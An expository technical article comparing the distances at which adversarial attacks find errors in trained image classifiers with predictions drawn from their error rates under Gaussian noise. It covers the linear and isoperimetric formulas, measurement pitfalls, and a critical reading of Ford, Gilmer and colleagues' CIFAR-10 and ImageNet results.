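# Comparing measured adversarial distances of trained networks with isoperimetric predictions

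## The two quantities: error under noise and distance to the nearest error

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters that a training procedure has adjusted to fit labelled examples. Classifiers make mistakes on images with random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. They also make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Adversarial examples surprised far more people than errors under noise did, and researchers have written many papers trying to explain them.

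In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019; also cited as Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, following the conference author order) argued that adversarial examples and errors under random noise have a common source. If a classifier mislabels a known fraction of the noisy copies of an image, and the region of mistakes has a flat edge, that fraction determines the distance to the nearest mistake. They ran attacks on several trained networks to see whether they found mistakes at about that distance, starting from both clean and noisy images. The same formula applies to both starting points, but they support different claims, and most of what follows distinguishes between them.

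### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so it is a point in a space of n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. Each number is between 0 and 1 on the scale used here. The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers, as in two or three dimensions.

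The error set, E, contains all inputs that the classifier labels incorrectly. Near a particular image, it contains all inputs that do not receive that image's correct label. This assumes, as Ford and colleagues state explicitly, that a noisy or slightly altered image of a frog is still an image of a frog. The assumption is uncontroversial for the small changes considered here.

The adversarial distance is the distance from an input to the nearest point of E. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define it as the length of the smallest change that alters the classifier's label. The two definitions agree when the original label is correct. Computing this distance exactly is infeasible for a large network. An attack instead searches for nearby errors, and the distance to an error it finds, called the attack distance, is at least as large as the adversarial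 distance. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) likewise states that an adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes.

Error under noise is easier to measure. Adding an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale, to each of the n numbers produces a noisy copy. The noise error rate, μ, is the probability that this copy falls in E. The fraction of errors among many noisy copies gives an estimate of μ. For example, ten errors in a thousand copies give an estimate of 0.01.

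### The linear prediction

If the decision boundary is a hyperplane, the error set is the half-space on the other side of it from a correctly labelled image x₀. Let d be the distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let w be the boundary's unit normal, pointing from x₀ toward it.

A noisy copy x₀ + z is an error exactly when the noise z carries it at least d in the direction w. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, however large it is. The part of the noise that counts is therefore the projection

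w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian. This one has mean zero and variance σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which equals σ² because w has length 1. A problem in thousands of dimensions has become a problem about one bell curve:

μ = P(w·z ≥ d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Solving for d gives the linear prediction,

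d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, carry out the same projection for Gaussian noise of any covariance, which may be stronger in some directions than in others or correlated between pixels. Their result depends on the spread of the noise along w. Independent noise of equal strength on every pixel has the same spread in all directions, so the formula can be applied without knowing which way the boundary faces. With correlated noise, we would have to find w first, which is most of the work of finding the adversarial example.

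With more than two labels, the error set of a linear classifier is a union of half-spaces, one for each wrong label. Ten labels give nine half-spaces, so μ is at least the probability that noise lands in the nearest one and at most nine times that probability. Franceschi and colleagues use this union bound for many classes. For μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the nearest error of a ten-label linear classifier is therefore between 0.23 and 0.31 away. The lower figure is the linear prediction, which is exact when one wrong label accounts for all the errors in noise.

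### A small distance and a long one

Ford and colleagues use the same two numbers in their worked example. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at distance 0.23. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

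The noise vector is far longer than the distance to the nearest error. Its squared length is a sum of n squared Gaussian draws, each averaging σ², so the squared length is about nσ² and the length about σ√n. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The length varies little from draw to draw. Latała's *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures* gives a bound under which, in any number of dimensions, the length differs from its median by more than 3σ with probability below 0.3%. Almost all noisy copies in the example are therefore between 5.2 and 5.9 from the clean image, while the nearest error is at 0.23, about 24 times closer.

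Divide the one length by the other and σ cancels:

σ√n / (−σΦ⁻¹(μ)) = √n / (−Φ⁻¹(μ)).

At a fixed error rate, the ratio of the typical noise length to the distance to the nearest error grows with the square root of the dimension n. Only the noise length grows, because the linear prediction for the distance does not depend on n. With the same σ, noise in three dimensions has a typical length of 0.17, which is shorter than the distance of 0.23. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the distance is still 0.23, but the typical noise length is 38.8, which is 167 times as long.

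Geometrically, the noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the clean image, and the flat boundary cuts a cap off it. In three dimensions, the cut for a cap with 1% of the sphere's surface lies 98% of the way from the centre to the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole, and the cut for a 1% cap lies only about 4% of the way out. Random noise moves the image almost entirely parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can move it straight towards the boundary.

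This square-root law predates the comparison with trained networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a linear classifier whose adversarial distance stays at 0.1 as the dimension grows. At 2,500 dimensions, its robustness to uniform random noise is at least 15 times larger, with a tolerated error rate of 1%. (For Gaussian noise, the ratio above is about 21.) Fawzi and colleagues proved a version for partly random, partly adversarial searches, in which the smallest label-changing perturbation must lie in a random subspace of m dimensions. For a linear classifier, the nearest error in that subspace is about √(n/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall, so the factor is only 10 when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. They extended such results to slightly curved boundaries, as did Franceschi and colleagues.

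The formula also shows that the distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as the error rate falls. At σ = 0.1, cutting μ from 1% to one in a million increases the predicted distance from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, enough noise to badly degrade an image, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ to put the nearest error farther away than 5.

### The isoperimetric bound

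All of this assumes a flat boundary, but a neural network's boundary is not flat. A classical theorem removes the assumption, though it requires a different starting point.

An isoperimetric problem is to enclose a given amount with as little boundary as possible. In the plane, where the amount is area, the solution is a disc. If the amount is instead the probability that a Gaussian sample lands in the set, the solution is a half-space. Borell, and independently Sudakov and Tsirel'son, proved this in the 1970s. *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures* (2026) lists several later proofs, including one that uses a functional inequality of Bobkov's.

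For present purposes the useful form concerns what happens when a set grows. Let E be any measurable set with probability μ under the noise, and let X be a noisy copy of the image. Then for every t ≥ 0,

P(X lies within t of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ),

with equality if E is a half-space. Latała states the inequality for σ = 1, and measuring all lengths in units of σ gives the version here. *The Anisotropic Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality and Ehrhard Symmetrization* (2023) proves a form for Gaussian noise of any covariance. In words, if one fattens an error set by t on all sides, a half-space gains the least probability. A set of the same probability in scattered pieces has more edge, so it swallows more of the noisy copies as it grows.

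The bound on distances now takes two lines. Suppose μ is below one half, and choose t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The two terms inside Φ cancel, the right-hand side is Φ(0) = ½, and so at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Hence

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

(If μ is one half or more, at least half of the noisy copies are errors already and the median distance is zero.)

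Varying t gives other quantiles besides the median. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. This holds for every classifier with that error rate, in any number of dimensions. Ford and colleagues point out that, for a given μ, the most robust model in this sense is one whose error set is a half-space. The only way to increase the bound is to make fewer errors in noise.

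### Clean images and noisy copies

The right-hand side of the isoperimetric bound is the same as the linear prediction. This is because, when the error set is a half-space, noise is as likely to move a copy towards the boundary as away from it, so the median noisy copy is exactly as far from the boundary as the clean image. For other error sets the two distances can be very different, and the theorem applies only to the distance from noisy copies. The formula gives the exact distance from the clean image when the error set is a half-space, but for error sets in general it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that distance.

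Two invented error sets make the point, both with σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions.

Suppose the errors are all points farther than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1% of noisy copies are that far out, so μ = 0.01 and the linear prediction is 0.23, as before. The clean image's true adversarial distance is 5.71, nearly 25 times the prediction. But the median noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image, so it is only 0.17 from the nearest error, which is within the bound of 0.23, as it must be.

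In the example with a flat boundary at distance 0.23, adding a ball of errors of radius 0.01, centred 0.02 from the clean image, reduces the distance to the nearest error to 0.01. But noise of length 5.54 essentially never lands in that ball, so μ, the linear prediction and the median distance from noisy copies do not measurably change.

This is possible because the clean image is a very untypical point of its own noise distribution. Its noisy copies lie roughly on a sphere around it, and hardly any come near it. A theorem about where most of the probability lies therefore cannot determine what surrounds the clean image. Applying the formula there requires an assumption about the shape of the error set, and whether trained networks satisfy that assumption has to be measured.

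For a single image, the nearest error found can be farther away or closer than the half-space prediction, and Ford and colleagues illustrate one case of each. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.04, they give a prediction of 0.081, and their attack found an error at 0.159, though a better attack might have found a closer one. (The error rate they print, 0.21%, would give a prediction of 0.115, which is also below the attack distance; a rate of 2.1% would give their figure.) For a picture of a panda from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any wrong label found one at 0.024, labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The 0.1% counts only the poodle labels, so the prediction for all wrong labels together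 may be somewhat shorter than 0.246, but the classifier would have to mislabel about 38% of the noisy copies to bring it down to 0.024.

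## How the comparison is made and how to read a gap

The measured distance to the nearest error can differ from the half-space prediction because the error set is not a half-space or because the measurements are inaccurate. The noise error rate is estimated from a finite sample, and an error in that estimate can skew the comparison in either direction. The distance is found by an attack, and if the attack misses the nearest error, the measured distance is too long.

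### The procedure

For one image, the comparison takes five steps.

1. Take an image that the classifier labels correctly, choose a noise scale σ, and run the classifier on many noisy copies, say a thousand.
2. Estimate the noise error rate μ as the fraction of copies that the classifier mislabels. Alternatively, fix μ at 0.01 and adjust σ until 1% of the copies are errors.
3. Compute the linear prediction, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With μ fixed at 0.01, this is 2.33σ.
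4. Run an attack from the clean image and record the Euclidean distance to the nearest error it finds.
5. Divide this attack distance by the linear prediction. The result is the distance ratio, which is 1 for a half-space and a perfect attack.

Ford and colleagues give the numbers needed for this comparison for one CIFAR-10 image and an ordinarily trained network. At σ = 0.05, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of noisy copies, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.106. Their attack found one at 0.12, so the ratio of measured to predicted distance is about 1.13.

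For the comparison from noisy images, the attack starts from many noisy copies, and step 4 uses the median distance instead of the single distance. The number in step 3 then serves as the isoperimetric bound.

### Sampling error

With 1,000 noisy copies and a true error rate of 0.01, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.003. This is nearly a third of the error rate, but it changes the linear prediction by only about 5 or 6%. An estimate one standard error too high lowers the prediction from 2.33σ to 2.22σ, and an estimate one standard error too low raises it to 2.46σ. With 10,000 copies, the change is under 2%.

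If the classifier gets all 1,000 copies right, the error rate μ could still be anything from zero to about 0.003, since a classifier with a rate of 0.003 would make no errors on 1,000 copies about 5% of the time. The linear prediction is therefore at least 2.75σ, with 95% confidence, but the data give no upper limit on it. This means the distance ratio has an upper limit but no lower one.

A model often makes no errors on a sample of noisy copies of an image. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 model on noise with σ = 0.1 and found an error rate of at least 10⁻³ on about 40% of test images. For each of the other 60%, a thousand noisy copies would yield fewer than one error on average.

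Adjusting σ until μ reaches 0.01 avoids the problem. This doesn't change the prediction for a half-space, but it can change it for other error sets. Suppose an image has μ = 10⁻⁶ at σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary. We would have to double the noise scale, to 0.20, to see errors 1% of the time. The noisy copies would then lie about 11.3 from the image instead of 5.5. If the boundary is not flat, the errors at that distance may have little to do with the ones nearby.

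### Estimating very rare errors

The alternative is to keep σ small and measure the tiny error rate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that plain sampling needs 10ʳ⁺² samples to estimate a probability of 10⁻ʳ within 10%. For μ = 10⁻⁶, that is a hundred million runs of the network for a single image.

Engineers face the same problem when they estimate how likely a slope or a bridge is to fail, and one of their standard methods, the first-order reliability method (FORM), uses the half-space formula. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes the method in four steps. The engineer transforms the uncertain quantities into independent standard Gaussian variables, searches for the failure point closest to the origin, replaces the failure surface with a hyperplane, and computes the failure probability from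 the hyperplane. If the closest failure point is at distance β, the estimate is Φ(−β). *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies FORM to a soil slope whose strength varies from place to place. Three approximate models of the slope gave β between 1.13 and 1.24, and hence failure probabilities between 0.107 and 0.130, all within the interval from direct simulation.

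If we put the clean image at the origin and measure lengths in units of σ, the closest failure point is the nearest adversarial example. The first-order reliability method (FORM) uses the linear prediction in reverse, estimating the probability of failure from the distance to that point. Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package for assessing the reliability of neural networks under noise, includes FORM and can use adversarial attacks to search for the failure point.

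FORM cannot be used for this comparison because the argument would be circular. If we convert an attack distance into μ with the FORM formula and then convert μ back into a predicted distance, the ratio of the two distances is 1 whatever the error set looks like. The hyperplane is also only a local approximation of the boundary, and *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) lists FORM among the local methods with well-known limitations. The comparison needs an estimate of μ that does not assume a flat boundary.

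*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare error by breaking it into a chain of more common events. Each noisy copy gets a score, which is the network's output for the strongest wrong label minus its output for the right one. The score is negative when the network is right and reaches zero at an error. The method starts with ordinary noisy copies and finds the level that, say, the top tenth exceed. It replaces the rest with duplicates of the survivors, then moves each duplicate at random in a way that is consistent with the Gaussian distribution but keeps the score above the level. Then it raises the level and repeats. Six rounds with a tenth surviving each time give a probability of 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶.

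In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) used the network's gradient to guide the random moves. They first checked the method on a linear model, where the half-space formula gives the exact answer. At an error rate of 10⁻⁶, gradients helped only when the number of network calls was small, but at 10⁻¹² they clearly helped even with more calls.

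Such estimators usually give values slightly below the true one and occasionally give values far above it, as Tit and colleagues note. An underestimate of μ makes the linear prediction too long and the distance ratio too small. But at μ = 10⁻⁶, a tenfold error in μ changes the prediction by only about 10%.

Importance sampling can need even fewer samples. It draws the noise around a known error instead of the clean image, and weights each sample by how likely the original noise was to produce it. For a half-space with μ = 10⁻⁶, centring the noise on the nearest error reaches 10% accuracy with about 550 samples instead of a hundred million. The method assumes, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), that a small neighbourhood of the most central failure point contains most of the failure probability.

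If a neural network's nearest error belongs to a small, isolated region, sampling around it will miss most of the errors that noise produces. Whether it does belong to such a region is nearly the question at issue here. Bai, Huang and colleagues instead search for a set of "dominating points" to sample around. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers this approach for a small classifier of handwritten digits, with two layers of 20 neurons, and finds that even this network has a huge number of such points.

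Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to decide where to sample. They report accurate estimates on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle images as large as ImageNet's. If the method is used for the distance ratio, one bad attack can spoil both the distance and the estimate of μ, a weakness that splitting does not have.

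### Attack error

Most attacks in these comparisons are forms of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier does on the input, and projects the result back into an allowed region, here a ball around the image. Because PGD is a local search, it can get stuck where no small step helps and miss a closer error elsewhere. It then overestimates the distance to the nearest error, and the measured ratio is too high by the same factor.

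PGD also searches for an error only within a given radius, so one has to vary the radius to measure a distance. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) double the radius when the attack fails and halve it when it succeeds, until they have one radius at which it fails and one at which it succeeds. They then use binary search between the two. A fixed maximum radius can bias the distances downward. Ford and colleagues capped theirs at 1, so their comparison from clean images used too small a distance for any image whose nearest error was farther away than that.

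The measured distance depends heavily on the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, 42 of them for Euclidean distance on five CIFAR-10 models, and allowed each 2,000 passes through the network per image. The true adversarial distances were unknown, so they used the shortest distance that any attack found for each image as the standard. An attack that always matches this standard scores 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best two Euclidean attacks scored 92.9% and the worst scored 22.6%. No attack reached 100%, so a combination of attacks finds closer errors than any single attack, and the true distances may be shorter still.

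The scale of these scores runs from the average distance in the standard up to the distance of the hardest image, so the scores are not percentages of distance. If the hardest image is three times as far from an error as the average one, a score of 92.9% means that the attack's distances are about 14% too long on average, and a score of 22.6% means that they are about two and a half times as long as they should be. A half-space would then seem to have a distance ratio of 1.14 with the better attack and 2.5 with the worse one.

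Results can differ widely between implementations of the same attack. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues tested two implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. One scored 95.9% for Euclidean distance and the other 36.2%. They note that the two used different loss functions by default.

### Averaging over images

If a paper reports the average noise error rate over a test set, putting that average into the formula gives too short a distance. The linear prediction rises more and more steeply as μ falls towards zero, so it is a convex function of μ for all μ below one half. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the predictions for each image is then at least as large as the prediction from the average error rate, and larger whenever the error rate varies between images.

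Suppose that σ = 0.1 and ten images all have half-spaces for error sets. Nine have μ = 10⁻⁴, so their nearest errors are at distance 0.372, and one has μ = 0.2, so its nearest error is at 0.084. The average distance is 0.343. But the average error rate is 2%, almost all of it due to the one bad image, and the formula predicts a distance of 0.205 for that rate. Even with a perfect attack, the ratio of average measured distance to predicted distance would be 1.67, although the ratio for each image is exactly 1.

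Applying the formula to each image and then averaging the predicted distances avoids this problem. Applying the formula to the median error rate also works, because a higher error rate μ always gives a shorter predicted distance, so the image with the median error rate also has the median predicted distance.

### A spike and a ball

Even with perfect measurements, the distance ratio can be far above or below 1. Two extreme error sets show how far, again with σ = 0.1 and a CIFAR-10 image.

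In the first example, the errors form a thin needle, 0.01 in radius, that points at the clean image and ends 0.01 away from it. As with the tiny ball of errors described earlier, random noise almost never lands in it. A thousand noisy copies would show no errors, so the linear prediction would be at least 0.275 and the ratio at most 0.04.

An error region much wider than the needle can also produce a small ratio. For example, the region could be a cylinder of radius 5 whose flat end is still 0.01 from the clean image. Near the image, the boundary would be flat out to a distance of 5 in every direction. But noise moves the image about 5.54 sideways, past the rim, and fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁴ lands inside the cylinder. The linear prediction is 0.79 and the ratio is 0.013. The formula works only if the boundary stays roughly flat out to the length of the noise, which is much farther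 than the nearest error.

The network in the earlier example, which is correct only inside a ball of radius 5.71 around the image, is at the other extreme. That radius is about 57σ and the linear prediction is 2.33σ, so the ratio is about 24.5.

In 3,072 dimensions with μ = 0.01, the distance to the nearest error can be at most 24.5 times the predicted distance. If the nearest error is at distance D, the error set lies outside the ball of radius D, so noise hits the set no more often than it leaves the ball. A measured ratio above 24.5 would therefore prove that the attack had missed a closer error. The limit grows with the square root of the dimension and is above 160 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

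The ball still obeys the isoperimetric bound, with a ratio from noisy copies of about 0.7 (0.17 divided by 0.23).

| Error set (σ = 0.1, 3,072 dimensions) | Distance from clean image | Linear prediction | Ratio from clean image | Ratio from noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything outside a ball | 5.71 | 0.23 | 24.5 | 0.7 |
| Cylinder of radius 5 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.013 | 0.7 |

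The ratios from the clean image differ by a factor of almost 2,000, while those from noisy copies barely differ. A ratio near 1 is therefore much more informative about the shape of the error set when it comes from clean images than when it comes from noisy copies.

### Reading the ratio

A ratio clearly below 1 is the easier result to trust. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the classifier on it, so the attack distance cannot be shorter than the true distance to the nearest error. Unless the estimate of μ is too low, some part of the error set is closer to the image than a half-space would be.

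A measured ratio near 1 is slightly weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the attack may have overestimated the distance. It shows only that the true ratio is about 1 or less. For example, if the attack's distances are 50% too long, an error set with a true ratio of 0.67 would have a measured ratio of 1.

A high ratio has two possible explanations. The boundary may enclose the image, as the ball does, so that errors really are farther away than the error rate under noise implies. Or the attack may have failed to find the nearest error, in which case the classifier is less robust than it appears. A ratio slightly above 1 needs neither explanation, since a linear classifier with ten labels can reach about 1.3 at μ = 0.01.

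Ford and colleagues propose the noise error rate, μ, as a check on this. They tested several published ImageNet defences, such as compressing the image before classifying it. Other researchers had already shown that these defences worked only by depriving attacks of useful gradients, and none of them reduced errors in noise. A defence that increases the attack distance but leaves μ unchanged therefore deserves suspicion. The check is not conclusive, because a boundary that came to enclose the image could have the same effect.

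Changing the noise scale σ slightly gives more information about the boundary's shape without requiring an attack. If μ is 1% and the boundary is flat, a 3% increase in σ raises μ to only 1.2%. For the ball, the same increase raises μ to about 50%, because nearly all noisy copies have almost the same length and so cross the edge at nearly the same noise scale.

One can also average the noisy copies of an image that the network mislabels. When the boundary is flat, these copies all share a small shift towards it, and their much larger sideways movements cancel out, so averaging enough of them gives a fairly close error without using a gradient. Ford and colleagues did this for the image with a ratio of 1.13. A typical noisy copy was 2.8 from the clean image, but the average of many mislabelled copies was only 0.33 away and the network still mislabelled it. If the boundary had been a sphere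 around the image, the mislabelled copies would have lain in all directions from it and their average would have been labelled correctly.

If the median attack distance, measured from noisy copies, exceeds the isoperimetric bound by more than sampling error can explain, the attack has missed closer errors.

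## Measurements from clean images

Ford and colleagues compared attack distances from clean images with the linear prediction for five networks. Three classify CIFAR-10 images. One of these was trained normally, one on images that an attack altered during training (adversarial training), and one on images with added random noise (Gaussian data augmentation). The other two were versions of Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, one trained normally and one with added noise. The study has no adversarially trained ImageNet network because the researchers knew of no robust one that was publicly available.

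The ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks came from a 2017 release by Madry and colleagues. The noise-augmented networks were trained for the study, using noise whose scale was drawn at random between 0 and 0.4 for each training image. A network "trained at σ = 0.4" was therefore trained on noise with an average scale of 0.2 and a maximum scale of 0.4.

### The plot

With the error rate μ fixed at 0.01, the linear prediction for each test image is 2.33σ₁, where σ₁ is the noise scale that gives this error rate. If the classifier had a single flat boundary, every image would lie on a line through the origin with slope 2.33 in a plot of PGD distance against σ₁.

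Each point in their plot shows the median σ₁ and median distance for a group of 50 test images, with bars for the middle half of the values. Most points lay close to the line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, towards larger distances. On average, adversarial training and noise training both increased σ₁ and the distance compared with ordinary training, but noise training increased σ₁ more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

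Accuracy figures in the same paper fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10 test images with shot noise, the graininess of a photograph taken in low light, an ordinary network was right 59.3% of the time, the adversarially trained one 82.8% and the noise-trained one 84.6%. With impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the figures were 53.3%, 68.8% and 84.5%. Training against an attack thus gave a good deal of protection against noise, though less than training on noise did. (For handwritten digits, adversarial training made errors in noise more frequent.)

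The difference between the two kinds of training is evidence against an exact linear law. If both networks fit the law, the one with the larger σ₁ would also have the larger distance. But the noise-trained network typically had the larger σ₁, and the adversarially trained network typically had the larger distance, so at least one of them must not fit the law.

It is harder to say how far the measurements are from the line, because Ford and colleagues give only a plot and a verbal summary, without a fitted slope or an average distance ratio. The line is also not quite the right standard for a linear classifier with many labels. With ten labels, the distance can be about 1.3 times the value on the line. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so up to 999 half-spaces can share the errors. The nearest half-space then has a probability of at least 0.01/999, or about one in 100,000, so it is at most 4.26σ₁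 away. An ImageNet point could therefore lie 1.8 times as high as the line without any curvature in the boundary.

### The cut-off at 1

How much the attack's maximum radius of 1 matters depends on σ₁.

| σ₁ | Linear prediction | Largest distance ratio the plot can show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.7 |

Suppose a group of images has σ₁ = 0.3 and its nearest errors are actually 1.4 away, twice the predicted distance. The plot would put the group at 1, so the ratio would appear to be 1.4 instead of 2. At σ₁ = 0.43, a group with errors twice as far away as predicted would fall exactly on the line.

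The points are medians, so the cut-off does not change them as long as fewer than half of a group's images have distances beyond 1. Points well below 1 are therefore unaffected. Points at or near 1, which come from the most robust images, may be lower than the true medians. Because the cut-off can only shorten distances, it cannot have created the adversarially trained network's upward departure, though it may have hidden part of it.

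For the noise-trained networks, the cut-off can have the opposite effect, because the plot puts any image with σ₁ above 0.43 below the line even when its boundary is perfectly flat. The noise-trained ImageNet network labelled 65.2% of test images correctly in noise of scale 0.4, against 74.2% without noise, so it probably had many images in this range. This could explain some of the apparent difference between noise training and adversarial training, but probably not all of it, since adversarial training also did better in the paper's separate tests against small attacks of fixed size.

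### What the medians conceal

The plot shows the median noise scale and the median distance, which may come from different images. For example, three images could have linear predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and attack distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Their ratios of distance to prediction would be 2, 1.5 and 0.33, so the formula would fit none of them. But both medians would be 0.2, so the plotted point would lie exactly on the line. The bars would not reveal the mismatch, because they also treat the two quantities separately.

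A median is also insensitive to extremes, including the images with the nearest errors, which would matter most to anyone worried about attacks. In a group of 50, a dozen images could have errors at a tenth of the predicted distance without moving the plotted median much, and they could also lie outside the bars.

A smaller problem is that images the network misclassifies without any noise satisfy the formula trivially, because Ford and colleagues assign them σ₁ = 0 and their distance to the nearest error is also 0. With ordinary training, the network misclassifies about a quarter of clean ImageNet test images. If the groups include these images, some of the agreement near the origin is not evidence for the formula.

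The plot is still good evidence about typical images, because a few odd images in each group cannot account for medians that stay near the line over a range of noise scales. It does not show how many untypical images there are.

### The frog and the panda

Ford and colleagues also published two pictures of slices through image space, with numbers for single images. Each slice is a plane through a clean image, a noisy copy that the network mislabels, and an error that PGD found when targeting a chosen wrong label. In both planes, the two errors lie in the same connected region, and the edge of that region looks roughly straight.

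The CIFAR-10 slice contains the error at distance 0.159, labelled "frog". The paper's printed error rate and predicted distance for this error are inconsistent. An error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 gives a predicted distance of 0.115, but the paper prints 0.081, which would require an error rate of about 2.1%.

The factor of ten suggests a misplaced decimal point, either in the printed rate or in the calculation. Alternatively, 0.21% may count only the frogs while the prediction uses all wrong labels, which could well total 2.1%. The distance ratio is 1.39 if the correct rate is 0.21%, and 1.96 if it is 2.1%. Either way, the attack found its error farther away than the formula predicts, and a ratio of 1.96 would make this a rather poor illustration of the half-space model.

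A single target label also changes what a linear classifier predicts. An image is classified as a frog if it scores higher for "frog" than for each of the other labels. In a linear classifier, each of those conditions defines a half-space, and the frog region is the overlap of these half-spaces, so it is convex. The whole region therefore lies behind the flat surface that passes through its nearest point to the clean image, at right angles to the line between them. Noise cannot hit the region more often than it hits the half-space beyond that surface, so for one label the linear prediction is the greatest distance that a linear classifier allows. An error at 0.159 with a limit of 0.115 means that the frog region is not convex or that PGD missed a closer image that the network classifies as a frog.

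The ImageNet slice starts from the panda image. The attack aimed at "miniature poodle" found an error at a distance of 0.189, which is 0.77 times the predicted 0.247 (the paper gives 0.246, presumably from an unrounded rate). A linear classifier could produce this result, because the distance to a single label may be shorter than the prediction.

The problem is the "indri" at 0.024, which is about a tenth of the poodle prediction. A flat boundary at that distance, 0.3 noise scales away, would put at least Φ(−0.3), or 38%, of noisy copies on the wrong side. Ford and colleagues do not give the total error rate, so the table shows the ratio for several possible rates.

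| Total noise error rate at σ = 0.08 | Linear prediction | Distance ratio for the error at 0.024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (poodles only) | 0.247 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.186 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.103 | 0.23 |
| 38% | 0.024 | 1.0 |

An error rate of 38% is conceivable, because an ordinary Inception v3 mislabelled about 60% of ImageNet pictures in Gaussian noise, averaged over five strengths. So either the network often mislabels the panda in moderate noise, or the panda has an error much closer than it would be with a flat boundary. No linear classifier could produce the second case, however many labels it has, because the nearest of several half-spaces is never closer than the formula predicts from their combined error rate. Measuring the panda's total error rate in noise once would show which is true.

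The slices alone cannot show whether the boundary is flat, because their appearance depends heavily on the choice of points. The poodle slice looks like a half-space but does not contain the indri. For the CIFAR-10 image with a distance ratio of 1.13, Ford and colleagues drew a plane through the clean image and two errors found by noise. Both errors lay very close to the boundary, but the boundary did not come near the clean image. A flat boundary would produce the same picture. Each noisy copy lies about 2.8 from the image, in a direction almost parallel to the boundary, so a plane through two of them meets the boundary at a shallow angle. If the boundary is 0.106 away at its nearest point, it is about 1.7 away within that plane. The plane would also miss a small isolated pocket of errors.

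### How much the agreement supports

According to the paper, adversarial examples appear at "roughly the distances we would expect from a linear model". The strength of this claim depends on how much deviation "roughly" allows.

The prediction is strong as a claim about scale. For a CIFAR-10 image with μ = 0.01, the distance ratio could be anything from almost 0 to 24.5. A typical ratio near 1 is therefore informative, and it explains why attacks succeed with changes that are tiny compared with the noise. In his slides *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer states under the heading "Linear Assumption" that a 1% error rate on random perturbations of length 79 implies an adversarial example at length 0.5. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, noise of that length has σ of about 0.20, and the formula gives 0.47. The noise is about 160 times as long as the predicted adversarial perturbation, so a 50% error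 in the prediction would be minor.

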